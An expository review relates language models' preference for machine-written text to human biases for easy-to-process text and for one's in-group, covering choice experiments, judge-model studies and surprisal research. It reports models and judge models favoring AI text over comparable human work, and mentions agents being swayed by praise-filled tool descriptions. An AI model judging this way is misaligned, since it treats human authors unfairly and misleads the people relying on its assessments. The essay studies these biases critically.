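# Human preferences for easy text and for one's own group as analogies for AI favoritism toward machines

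## Machine favoritism and the two human biases it is compared with

Language models are programs that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. With further training, they answer questions and make choices for users, and their options now often include text written by other language models. AI favoritism toward machines is a model's tendency to choose, believe or reward machine-written text, or machine counterparts, over equally good human ones.

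Psychologists know of two human biases that look like AI favoritism toward machines. People like and believe what they can take in easily. They also favor members of their own group, even when the group is based on an arbitrary label. Either bias could be a guide to what language models do, but the two predict different things and call for different remedies.

### The experiment with products, papers and films

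Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a design from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers the same application under a Swedish-sounding or an Arab-sounding name. This study varied the prose style instead of the name. The researchers collected 109 product listings from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a rival description of every item. The same models then chose between a human text and a machine text, shown side by side without labels saying which was which. Each pair was shown twice, in opposite orders.

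The researchers tried to hold the content constant. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a bare list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writing model received the full paper without its abstract, plus a word limit, because without one its abstracts ran two to three times as long as the human ones. The control was loosest for films, where the model received only the title and year, so its summary could differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

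The prompts asked the model to choose an item, not to judge the writing. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the wording. In the product prompt, a client wanted a decision, and the model had to recommend one product even if the two were "more or less functionally identical". For papers, the model had to pick the one that better suited a literature review.

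Models might choose machine text because it is better, which would not be bias. To check this, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, make the same choices without knowing which text came from a machine. They counted as bias only the amount by which the models chose machine text more often than the research assistants did.

| Items | Writer of the machine text | People chose it | Models chose it | Gap in points |
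|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The gap is large for products. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) puts it at 26 to 59 points, depending on which model is choosing. For papers and films, people also leaned toward GPT-4's text, so part of the models' preference there may be a response to quality. Six assistants per kind of item is also a small baseline, and the researchers call it preliminary.

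Some of the models also tended to choose by position. GPT-4 chose whichever film came first 73% of the time. When every pair appears in both orders, a model that always chooses the first text will pick the machine text exactly half the time, so this habit mostly hides a preference for machine text rather than creating one.

The main dispute is over what the models were responding to. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal, Yu (2025) objected that the models were never explicitly told who wrote the texts. They may have been reacting to regularities of style, in which case "group bias" would be the wrong name. Yu also suspected that some of the human writing was less polished. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that online sellers often hire professionals to write their listings and that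 academics put a lot of work into abstracts. They largely agreed with Yu about style. They wrote that identity is mostly a useful frame for the design, and that the results would also fit a halo effect, in which AI style leads a model to rate whatever the text describes more highly. They still regard that as a fault, since a listing's style is poor evidence about the product.

A more mundane possibility is that machine-written listings win because they contain more sales talk. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that filling a tool's description with uncheckable praise raised the share of trials in which AI agents picked that tool by about 43 percentage points. In the 2024 version of the product experiment, the researchers noticed that their first prompt produced overstated listings, so they tried a second one without the instruction to attract buyers. The models still preferred machine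 text. This counts against sales talk as the whole explanation, though a model may well praise a product without being told to.

### A shared taste

Because the same five models wrote and chose, the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five grid. The diagonal holds the cases in which a model judged its own text. Żatuchin rebuilt the three grids from the original study's public files, 21,828 valid trials in all, and fitted this equation to each:

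y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of trials in which chooser j took writer i's text over the human one, and μ is the overall level. The term a_i is the appeal of writer i's text to every chooser, b_j is chooser j's general lean toward machine text, and e_ij is noise. The bracket equals 1 when writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra share of trials in which a model chooses its own text, beyond what the other terms predict.

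The premium was small. On products, the models chose their own text in 78.8% of trials and other models' text in 77.5%, which makes γ = +0.013. It was −0.010 on papers, +0.054 on films and +0.019 for all three together. To test whether chance could explain the pooled figure, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as "self" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the 120 gave a premium at least as large as the true assignment did, so p = 0.14. The pooled test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, so a large own-model effect is very unlikely in these data. The test could easily have missed a premium of three points or less.

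What the choosers have in common is far bigger. Each of the five took GPT-4's product text between 77% and 95% of the time, where people took it 36% of the time. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses the interest. Anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.)

Own-model effects also appear in other settings. The University of Maryland's Smith School (2026) describes a hiring study by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang in which models tended to prefer résumés that the same model had written. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 prefers answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people do. A comparison with people alone cannot show whether this preference is specific to OpenAI's judge, because a judge from another company might share it. The grid is designed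 to separate those two possibilities.

### Newer models

No one seems to have rerun the experiment directly on 2026 models. The closest study uses a judge model, a language model asked to score texts or choose between them. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare anonymous literature reviews written by people and by AI systems such as GPT-5.2. The AI drafts won 23.0% of the decided matches against human drafts. The judge model Qwen3-235B then judged 500 of the comparisons. It ranked the AI systems in much the same order as the experts had, but it placed the human drafts eighth of ten for overall usefulness, while the experts had placed them first. Its Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, were 2,490 for GPT-5.2 and 310 for the human drafts.

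However, the judge ranked the human drafts above those of GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would be odd if it favored machine authorship as such. Its judgments of overall usefulness matched those of a second judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in about 75% of cases, but matched the experts' in only 61%. The agreement between the two models looks like another instance of Żatuchin's shared taste, in different models and a different kind of writing.

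*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found a similar result for fiction, using blind ratings of 100 human and 100 machine stories on 11 qualities. People's ratings differed significantly on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both favored the machine stories. The judge model scored the machine stories higher on all 11 and gave every machine story full marks on six. The tendency depends on the material, though. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found no such preference when models chose blind between literary passages, and they picked the AI passage about half the time.

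The evidence from peer review is harder to interpret. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave machine-written papers higher scores than matched human ones. Among the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps, human annotators preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine paper 33.3%. Because these pairs were the most extreme, the result is weak evidence about typical pairs. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution, based on more than 125,000 pairings of papers and reviews. AI-assisted reviews at first seemed especially lenient toward AI-assisted papers. But fully machine-written reviews gave ratings in a narrow range and failed to separate good papers from bad. A reviewer that does this will seem generous to any group whose papers are weaker, whoever wrote them.

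### Ease and membership

The first candidate explanation is a preference for easy text. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person perceives, reads or recalls something, which the person can often feel. Repetition is one way to increase it. People come to like things more after repeated encounters (the mere exposure effect) and to believe statements more after hearing them repeatedly (the illusory truth effect). The machine counterpart would be a model that rates a text more highly because the text is easy for it to predict. This preference would depend only on the text, so the model could favor machine writing without any information that machines write prose.

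The second bias is in-group favoritism, which means giving more to someone, or trusting them more, because they belong to one's own group. The psychologist Henri Tajfel's experiments showed that it appears even in minimal groups, whose members share an arbitrary label but no history, contact or interests. A model with this bias would favor machine text because a fellow machine wrote it, so it would need some belief, however implicit, that both it and the author are machines.

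The five models in Laurito's study would have had to form that belief from style alone, and models of their time were bad at this. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written a document's prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The membership explanation is therefore unlikely for the original result but much more plausible for current models. Even now, a model that can identify machine prose when asked may not do so unprompted while comparing two products.

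Labels can help separate the explanations because they change what a judge believes about authorship without changing the text. In *The human-authorship halo*, an accurate AI label lowered the models' choice of AI passages to about 40%, and a false human label raised it above 60%. In that study, believing that a machine wrote a passage made the models less likely to choose it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared blind and labeled judgments by ten models, including GPT-5.5. According to Żatuchin's summary, the label "self" alone shifted scores.

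### Surprisal and perplexity

The ease explanation needs a measure of ease for a machine. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that does come is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(x_t) = −ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

A token the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0, and the value climbs as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of N tokens:

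perplexity = exp[(1/N) × Σ surprisal(x_t)]

If a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, their surprisals are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.693. The average is 0.924, and the perplexity is exp(0.924) = 2.52. Loosely, the model was as unsure at each step as if it faced two and a half equally likely options. A second text with the probabilities 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1 has an average surprisal of 1.997 and a perplexity of 7.37, so the first text is easier for this model.

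The same text can have a low perplexity under one model and a high one under another. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity under that model, so a simple version of the ease explanation implies that each chooser should favor its own writing most. That is hard to reconcile with Żatuchin's grids. The explanation could still hold if models trained on much the same text also assign low perplexity to much the same prose. Anyone could check this by computing the original texts' perplexity under Llama, Mixtral and Qwen, whose weights are public. Other studies have linked low perplexity to higher scores from judge models.

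### What "the same bias" could mean

If a model favors easy text or other machines, saying that it has the corresponding human bias could mean three things.

A model could inherit a bias toward machines from its training text or from human ratings. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using example answers and rewarded preferences, many of which come from human raters. A bias from the text should already be present in the base model, whereas one from raters should appear after post-training and change when the ratings change. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models showed clear in-group favoritism, but only some of the post-trained ones did, which suggests that it came from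 the text. The models that made the choices in Laurito's study had all been through post-training, so we can't tell from that experiment at which stage their preference arose. Inheritance also doesn't easily explain favoritism toward machines, because the "we" in human writing refers to humans, and a model that simply copied it would favor people.

A stronger claim is that the mechanisms are parallel, meaning that some process in the model serves the same function as the human one, whatever its origin. Showing this requires intervention. To test for a preference for easy text, a researcher would change the perplexity of texts without changing their content and see whether the model's choices change too. To test for group favoritism, the researcher would keep the text fixed and change whether the model classifies its author as human or machine.

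People and models have only a surface resemblance if they behave alike for different reasons. The sign is that the behavior persists when its supposed cause is absent. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. That choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits, since 12 is more than 11, but the models' own later choices leaned toward Tenits anyway. The prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which may have invited the inference. Still, the case shows that inheritance and surface resemblance can occur together, because models can copy a behavior from people without the reason people had for it. If sales talk explains the product listings, that result also has only a surface resemblance to either human bias.

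## Repeated exposure and ease of processing in people

Psychologists studied repetition before they studied ease of processing. The social psychologist Robert Zajonc ran the founding experiments on the mere exposure effect in the 1960s, and argued that it occurs even when people gain nothing from the exposure.

### Repetition and liking

Zajonc (1968), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, began with a standard count of printed English, in which "good" appeared 5,122 times and "bad" 1,001 times. Across 555 adjectives, the logarithm of a word's frequency correlated at 0.83 with how much students said they would like a person it described. But the correlation doesn't show whether exposure causes liking. People may like roses because roses are common, or growers may plant many roses because people like them.

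To settle the direction of causation, Zajonc controlled the exposure himself. He told 72 students that they were in a study of pronouncing foreign words, then showed them seven-letter nonsense words for about two seconds at a time and had them say each one aloud. Over 86 trials, two of the words came up once, other pairs came up 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, and two more words never came up. Zajonc then said that all twelve were Turkish adjectives and asked the students to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good or bad a meaning each one had. He rotated the words through the frequencies from student to student, so a word that happened to sound nice could not produce the result.

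Practice also makes a word easier to say, which might have been the real cause. So in a second experiment, students only looked at characters resembling Chinese, which they could not pronounce. A third experiment used yearbook photographs of men, and the students rated how much they might like each man.

| Items | Mean rating, never shown | Mean rating, shown 25 times | Items rated higher after 5–25 showings than after 0–2 |
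|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

Ratings rose by around one point on a seven-point scale. The rise was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to two added about as much as going from ten to twenty. The effect should therefore be large for unfamiliar things and tiny for familiar ones. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect with ordinary English words. He argued that ten more encounters hardly matter to someone who has already met a word a thousand times. This also limits the comparison with machines, because product listings consist mostly of ordinary words, and repeating those has little effect on people's ratings.

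Zajonc himself explained the effect by fear rather than ease of processing, suggesting that animals and people are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad follows. In a fourth experiment, he measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 14 students as they saw nonsense words. The response to a word shrank over its first seven or eight showings and then leveled off.

Later meta-analyses confirmed the effect, but only up to a point. In Robert Bornstein's 1989 analysis of 208 experiments, the average correlation between exposure and liking was r = 0.26, which corresponds to roughly half a standard deviation. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues fitted curves to the results of 81 articles and found an inverted U, in which liking rises with early exposures and falls after many. Zajonc had left open whether this would happen. The decline is hard to explain if ease alone drives liking,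 because a picture should be at least as easy to process on the fiftieth showing as on the twentieth. Something else, such as boredom, must eventually outweigh the ease.

### Repetition and belief

The founding experiment on the illusory truth effect came nine years later, in Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). In three sessions held two weeks apart, college students rated how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and similar subjects, and were chosen so that few students would know the answers. Twenty of them appeared in every session, and the other forty were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, with gains for both true and false ones, while ratings of the other statements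 did not change.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who could give the right answer when asked directly. For instance, some people who knew what a kilt was became more likely to accept that the short pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari.

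An experiment by Ian Begg and colleagues shows that people don't believe repeated statements only because they remember hearing them and reasonably take that as support. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) describe the experiment in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. Participants heard statements in a man's or a woman's voice and learned that everything one of the two said was false. Later they still judged the statements from the lying voice true more often than statements they had never heard. Anyone who remembered the source should have done the opposite. The participants had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements were still easier for them to process.

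### Ease without repetition

If repetition works by making things easier to process, then other ways of making them easier should have the same effect. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 109 participants. In one, an image flashed before each picture, and people found the picture prettier when the two matched. In another, pictures with stronger contrast against the background looked prettier and less ugly. In the last, people liked pictures more, and disliked them less, when they stayed on the screen longer.

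Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether ease of reading also affects belief. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected from guessing, and the easy ones significantly more often. Color has nothing to do with geography, so this is good evidence that ease alone can affect belief. The effect was small, at about d = 0.13, or roughly a quarter the size of the average effect of repetition.

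Wording, like color, can affect how true a statement seems. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which has the same meaning but doesn't rhyme. They also describe work on artificial grammars, in which people studied strings of letters generated by hidden rules and then identified new strings faster if these followed the same rules. So people can find something easy to process even if they haven't seen it before, as long as it fits a pattern they have picked up.

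A 1993 experiment by Bruce Whittlesea is the closest of these to a test of surprisal. People read a sentence in which the last word was either predictable ("stormy seas tossed the boat") or not ("stormy seas tossed the lamp"). They pronounced the predictable words faster and rated them as more pleasant. But Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, point out that people may have been rating how coherent the sentence was and not the word itself. This weakens the experiment as a human precedent for a model that favors low-perplexity text. The same ambiguity will affect any test on language models that makes a text less predictable by making it less coherent.

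### Is ease pleasant, or do people misread it?

People may like things that are easy to process because ease feels good. On this view, known as hedonic fluency, taking in a picture easily gives a person a brief, mild pleasure, which raises their rating of the picture. Ease could be pleasant because it means that the attempt to recognize something is going well, or because easy things tend to be familiar and therefore safe. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, went further, proposing that beauty itself depends on how easily the viewer can process an object.

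In misattribution theories, repetition or contrast changes how a picture feels to process, but the feeling is neutral rather than pleasant. People answering a question about the picture need to account for the feeling, so they take it as evidence about whatever they were asked. They decide that they like the picture when asked how much they like it, and should decide that they dislike it more when asked how much they dislike it. These theories also imply that people should discount the feeling once they know that something irrelevant caused it.

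The two theories make different predictions about disliking. If ease is pleasant, it should never increase disliking, and it might produce a bodily response before the person gives any rating. If ease is neutral, it should strengthen negative judgments as readily as positive ones, without an emotional response. The 1998 finding that easy pictures looked less ugly seems to support the pleasure theory. But defenders of the neutral theory, misattribution, replied that "disliking" is an unnatural thing to rate, so people work out how much they like the picture and then reverse the answer.

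Winkielman and Cacioppo tried to avoid this problem by recording from facial muscles. The cheek muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth becomes slightly more active with positive feelings, and the brow muscle with negative ones, even when no expression is visible. In their first study, 16 students looked at drawings of ordinary things such as a horse or an airplane. Before each drawing, they saw an outline for about 16 milliseconds that either matched the drawing, making it easier to process, or did not. Eight students reported only their positive reactions and eight only their negative ones. In the positive group, matching outlines increased cheek activity (p = 0.04) and raised the average rating from 2.19 to 2.46 on a four-point scale. In the negative group, matching outlines made no difference to the ratings, contrary to what misattribution predicts.

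The second study had 22 students and varied how long each drawing stayed on the screen, from 300 to 900 milliseconds. All the students rated the drawings on one scale from dislike to like. They showed more cheek activity (p = 0.03) and more liking (p = 0.003) for drawings that stayed on the screen longer, although none said they had noticed any difference in duration. The muscle response came within two seconds of the drawing's disappearance and the rating 15 seconds after it, so the response was probably not just preparation for a favorable answer.

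The samples are small, and the muscle results only just reach significance. In the first study, the cheek response appeared only in the eight students who were looking for positive reactions. If ease is pleasant in itself, the other eight should have shown it too. The second study helps a little, since its students were attending to both kinds of reaction. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) cites several later studies with the same cheek response, so the case for some pleasure in ease no longer depends on these 38 people.

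Ease of processing may not explain the whole effect of exposure, however. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which people came to like repeated letters, invented words and abstract images more when they also rehearsed them mentally. The standard account, that people mistake ease of perception for liking, does not explain this gain.

### Ease as a learned cue to truth

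Pleasure is a better explanation for liking than for belief, since a statement can be pleasant to read and obviously false. Christian Unkelbach proposes that people learn to use ease as a sign of truth because, in ordinary life, statements that are easy to process are more often true than false. If he is right, people who repeatedly find that easy statements are false should start to use ease as a sign of falsehood.

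Unkelbach (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect* by training people. Participants first judged statements with well-known answers, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold". For one group, all the true statements were in high-contrast, easy-to-read colors and all the false ones were in low-contrast colors. For another group, the colors were reversed. Then everyone judged obscure claims, such as whether cactuses can reproduce without fertilization. The first group showed the usual effect and believed the easy-to-read claims more, while the second group believed the hard-to-read ones more.

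In one experiment, the reversal carried over to a different source of ease. Participants who had learned from color contrast that ease meant falsehood also became more doubtful of repeated statements. That result alone would suggest that people have one general sense of ease and can't tell where it comes from. In later experiments, however, the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between contrast and truth, and what people had learned about contrast did not transfer to repetition when the two varied independently in the same test. People can apparently separate sources of ease when the task makes the difference noticeable.

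Is it a mistake to believe what comes easily? Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to answer this:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Suppose half the claims a person might encounter are true, and the person has already heard 30% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Suppose also that a claim feels easy to process exactly when the person has heard it before. The probability that an easy claim is true is then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75, so ease is a useful cue for this person, although a quarter of the easy claims are false. If the person had heard the same share of true and false claims, the probability would be 0.5 and the cue would be useless.

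This argument holds only if most of what people hear is true. Reber and Unkelbach assume this instead of measuring it, but it is plausible for everyday facts. Speakers usually try to tell the truth, and a fact has only one correct version to repeat, while errors about it can vary. In Hasher's experiment, repetition was unrelated to truth, so people made mistakes by relying on a habit that may serve them well elsewhere. The argument is weaker for ease that comes from color or rhyme, which has no obvious link to truth even outside the laboratory. Misattribution explains these cases, because people have learned that ease is a good sign and apply that lesson here too.

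Learning explains the direction of the effect, and this explanation fits other evidence that the process has separable parts. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl used a statistical model to separate the influence of remembering a statement from that of how easy it is to process. They concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people don't interpret and use that ease automatically.

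### Hard-to-read fonts and careful thinking

One well-known extension of these ideas failed. If ease makes people feel that all is well, then difficulty might put them on guard and make them think harder. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students a short test of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the test in a clear font, 90% got at least one question wrong, compared with 35% of those who read it in small gray italics.

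In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct answers. They also found no benefit when they looked separately at people of higher or lower ability and at different settings.

This failure does not undermine the findings on liking and belief, which concern how people rate things when they have little other information. But it does mean that a reader who likes a text less because it is difficult is not necessarily reading it more critically.

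### Expectations and goals

Ease also seems to matter more when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach describe a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams that used real words, easy-to-read invented words such as "hension", and hard-to-read invented words such as "stofwus". People read the real words fastest, but they most often falsely remembered having seen the easy invented ones. People expect real words to be easy to read, but when a meaningless word is easy, they look for a reason and conclude that they must have seen it before. Similarly, easy-to-read statements gain more credibility when they follow a run of harder ones.

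How easy something is to process also depends on the task. In an experiment that Winkielman and colleagues review, people liked androgynous faces when they only had to detect that a face was present. When they had to sort faces into male and female, the same faces became hard to process and people disliked them. Familiarity can reverse a preference in a similar way. People usually prefer a blend of two strangers' faces to either original, because the blend is closer to a typical face, but they prefer the originals if they know the two individuals well.

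People also interpret ease according to their beliefs about what it means. Winkielman and Schwarz asked participants to recall either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. Participants who were told that bad events are hard to remember took the difficulty of recalling twelve as a sign of an unhappy childhood. Those who were told that an uneventful, pleasant childhood is hard to remember drew the opposite conclusion. Shoppers sometimes think less of a product advertised in an easy-to-read font, presumably because the product seems common. A reader who finds a text easy may decide that its author is a good writer or simple-minded.

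Finally, people do not always want things to be easy to process. Someone looking for a train platform wants a clear answer, but someone who enjoys ambiguous films may be disappointed by one that is easy to follow. Ease can also confirm an unwelcome impression. People judge a face that fits their idea of a criminal more harshly than one that fits it less well, although the better-fitting face is easier to process.

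Winkielman and colleagues conclude that ease of processing usually raises evaluations, and that expectations, beliefs and goals can weaken or reverse the effect. This theory fits the evidence better than a rule that easy means good, but it is harder to refute because a suitable belief or goal can explain almost any result afterward. It makes a firm prediction only when researchers measure or set those beliefs beforehand, as in the childhood experiment and Unkelbach's training. Winkielman and colleagues also list untested parts of the theory, including whether a political message feels easier to process when it agrees with the listener's values.

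### What a machine version would need

Together, the human experiments describe a process with three parts. A language model's preference for predictable text could count as a parallel mechanism only if the model had a counterpart to each part.

The analogy requires that some things be easier to process than others. People show this difference by recognizing repeated or predictable items faster and with fewer errors. An ordinary language model carries out the same number of computing steps for a predictable token as for a surprising one, so it saves no time. The counterpart in a model would have to be a difference in surprisal, which is lower for tokens the model rated as more probable.

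Ease of processing can influence a later judgment only if it is registered somewhere. People often experience it as a feeling, but Winkielman and colleagues argue that the mind can monitor its own processing without conscious experience. They cite early computer models that measured ease by how quickly a network settled or how many of its units changed state. A machine version therefore doesn't require a model that feels anything, but some record of how predictable the text was must still be available when the model chooses between two products. Low surprisal at each token is not enough without that record.

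In people, the rule that turns ease of processing into a judgment might be that ease is pleasant, that ease must be due to whatever the question is about, or that easy statements are usually true. Unkelbach's experiment shows that people can relearn the rule while the difference in ease stays the same. A model could have learned such a rule in training if predictable text tended to be accurate or to earn high ratings. If so, training it on examples where predictable text is worse should weaken or reverse its preference. If the preference did not change, it would more likely come from something else that tends to accompany predictable text, such as sales talk.

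## Predictability and repetition inside language models

### Surprisal and reading times

People read a word faster when the words before it make it likely. Most English speakers would complete "The children went outside to" with "play", and they read "play" faster there than after "My brother came inside to". Smith and Levy (2013) measured this effect in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* by combining two large sets of reading times with a language model's estimates of each word's probability.

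In the simplest theory, readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time when they guess wrong. If they guess a word as often as it really occurs in that context, with probability P, then on average:

reading time = t_baseline + (1 − P) × t_incorrect

Under this theory, a word with a 1 in 100 chance should take almost as long to read as a word with a 1 in 10,000 chance, because readers would hardly ever guess either one. Smith and Levy found instead that reading time follows the logarithm of the probability, from nearly certain words down to one-in-a-million ones. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 adds as much reading time as going from near certainty to 1 in 100. Since surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, reading time rises linearly with surprisal.

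Smith and Levy offer one explanation for this shape. They suppose that a reader takes in a word as a series of small pieces, and that less predictable pieces take longer. The probability of the word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, while its reading time is the sum of their times. A logarithm turns products into sums, so if the pieces are small enough, the total time is proportional to the word's surprisal.

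Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, found a logarithmic effect in six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. Brothers and Kuperberg had reported a linear effect of probability in 2021, but a 2026 replication with eye tracking found a logarithmic one, according to the entry *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* in FORRT's public record of replications. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, found that surprisal improved predictions of reading time in all three Chinese collections they tried, although two earlier studies had found little or no effect in Chinese.

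A model's surprisal is a good measure of how hard a word is for people. This makes it the natural candidate for measuring ease in a machine, but it doesn't show that anything is easy or hard for the model.

### Better models are worse guides to human readers

As language models get better at predicting text, they predict people's reading times better up to a point, and then worse. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, using data from 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In each family, surprisal fit the reading times less well with every increase in model size. Shain and colleagues likewise got a better fit from the small version of GPT-2 than from GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters.

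Oh and Schuler traced much of the problem to nouns and adjectives, including names. Large models are trained on so much text that they can predict a name that would surprise most readers, so their predictions underestimate how long people spend reading it. More training has a similar effect to larger size. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models fit human readers best after about two billion tokens of training, a small fraction of what current models receive.

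Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that readers' eyes respond mainly to simple, short-range statistics. In data from 470 readers, reading time correlated best with how common a word is overall, or how likely it is given only the word before it. The correlation was weaker when the word's probability was based on more context. This may be because readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds and have to start planning the eye movement before that, probably too early to have fully worked out what the preceding text means. A large model, by contrast, uses all of the context at every word.

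The reversal does not always occur. Zhu and colleagues trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same text. The larger models fit readers of a detective novel better than the smaller ones did, but fit readers of news reports worse.

The texts that are easiest for a strong model may not be the easiest for a human reader. This difference doesn't rule out a parallel mechanism, since two people with different reading habits also find different texts easy. But it means that people and models could both prefer easy text and still choose different product listings.

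### Predictable text saves a model no work

People save time and effort when they read predictable words quickly. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, saves neither, because it passes every token through the same stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest model that Oh and Schuler tested has 64, and a token goes through all of them whether its probability is 0.99 or 0.0001. The amount of computation therefore depends on the length of the text and not on how predictable it is.

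Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can write more about a text that is hard to assess, but each token of that reasoning still passes through every layer. The early computer models of human fluency measured ease by how long a network took to settle into a stable state, but a transformer has no such settling time when it reads a prompt.

Researchers also usually calculate surprisal from outside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it produces probabilities for the next token at every position, but the software normally ignores them until the prompt ends. To get the surprisal, a researcher keeps those probabilities and looks up the one for the token that came next. Later positions in the network can use intermediate results from earlier ones, which contain much of the prediction. A model could therefore learn to register that a token was unexpected, but nothing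 in the design guarantees that it does.

### Do models' judgments draw on their own probabilities?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether what a model answers about language agrees with the probabilities it assigns. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in log probability between the two sentences:

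Δ_direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the prompted measure, they asked questions such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They presented the sentences in both orders so that a bias toward answering "1" could not affect the result.

Both measures usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was about 0.25. On pairs where the models differed, the correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

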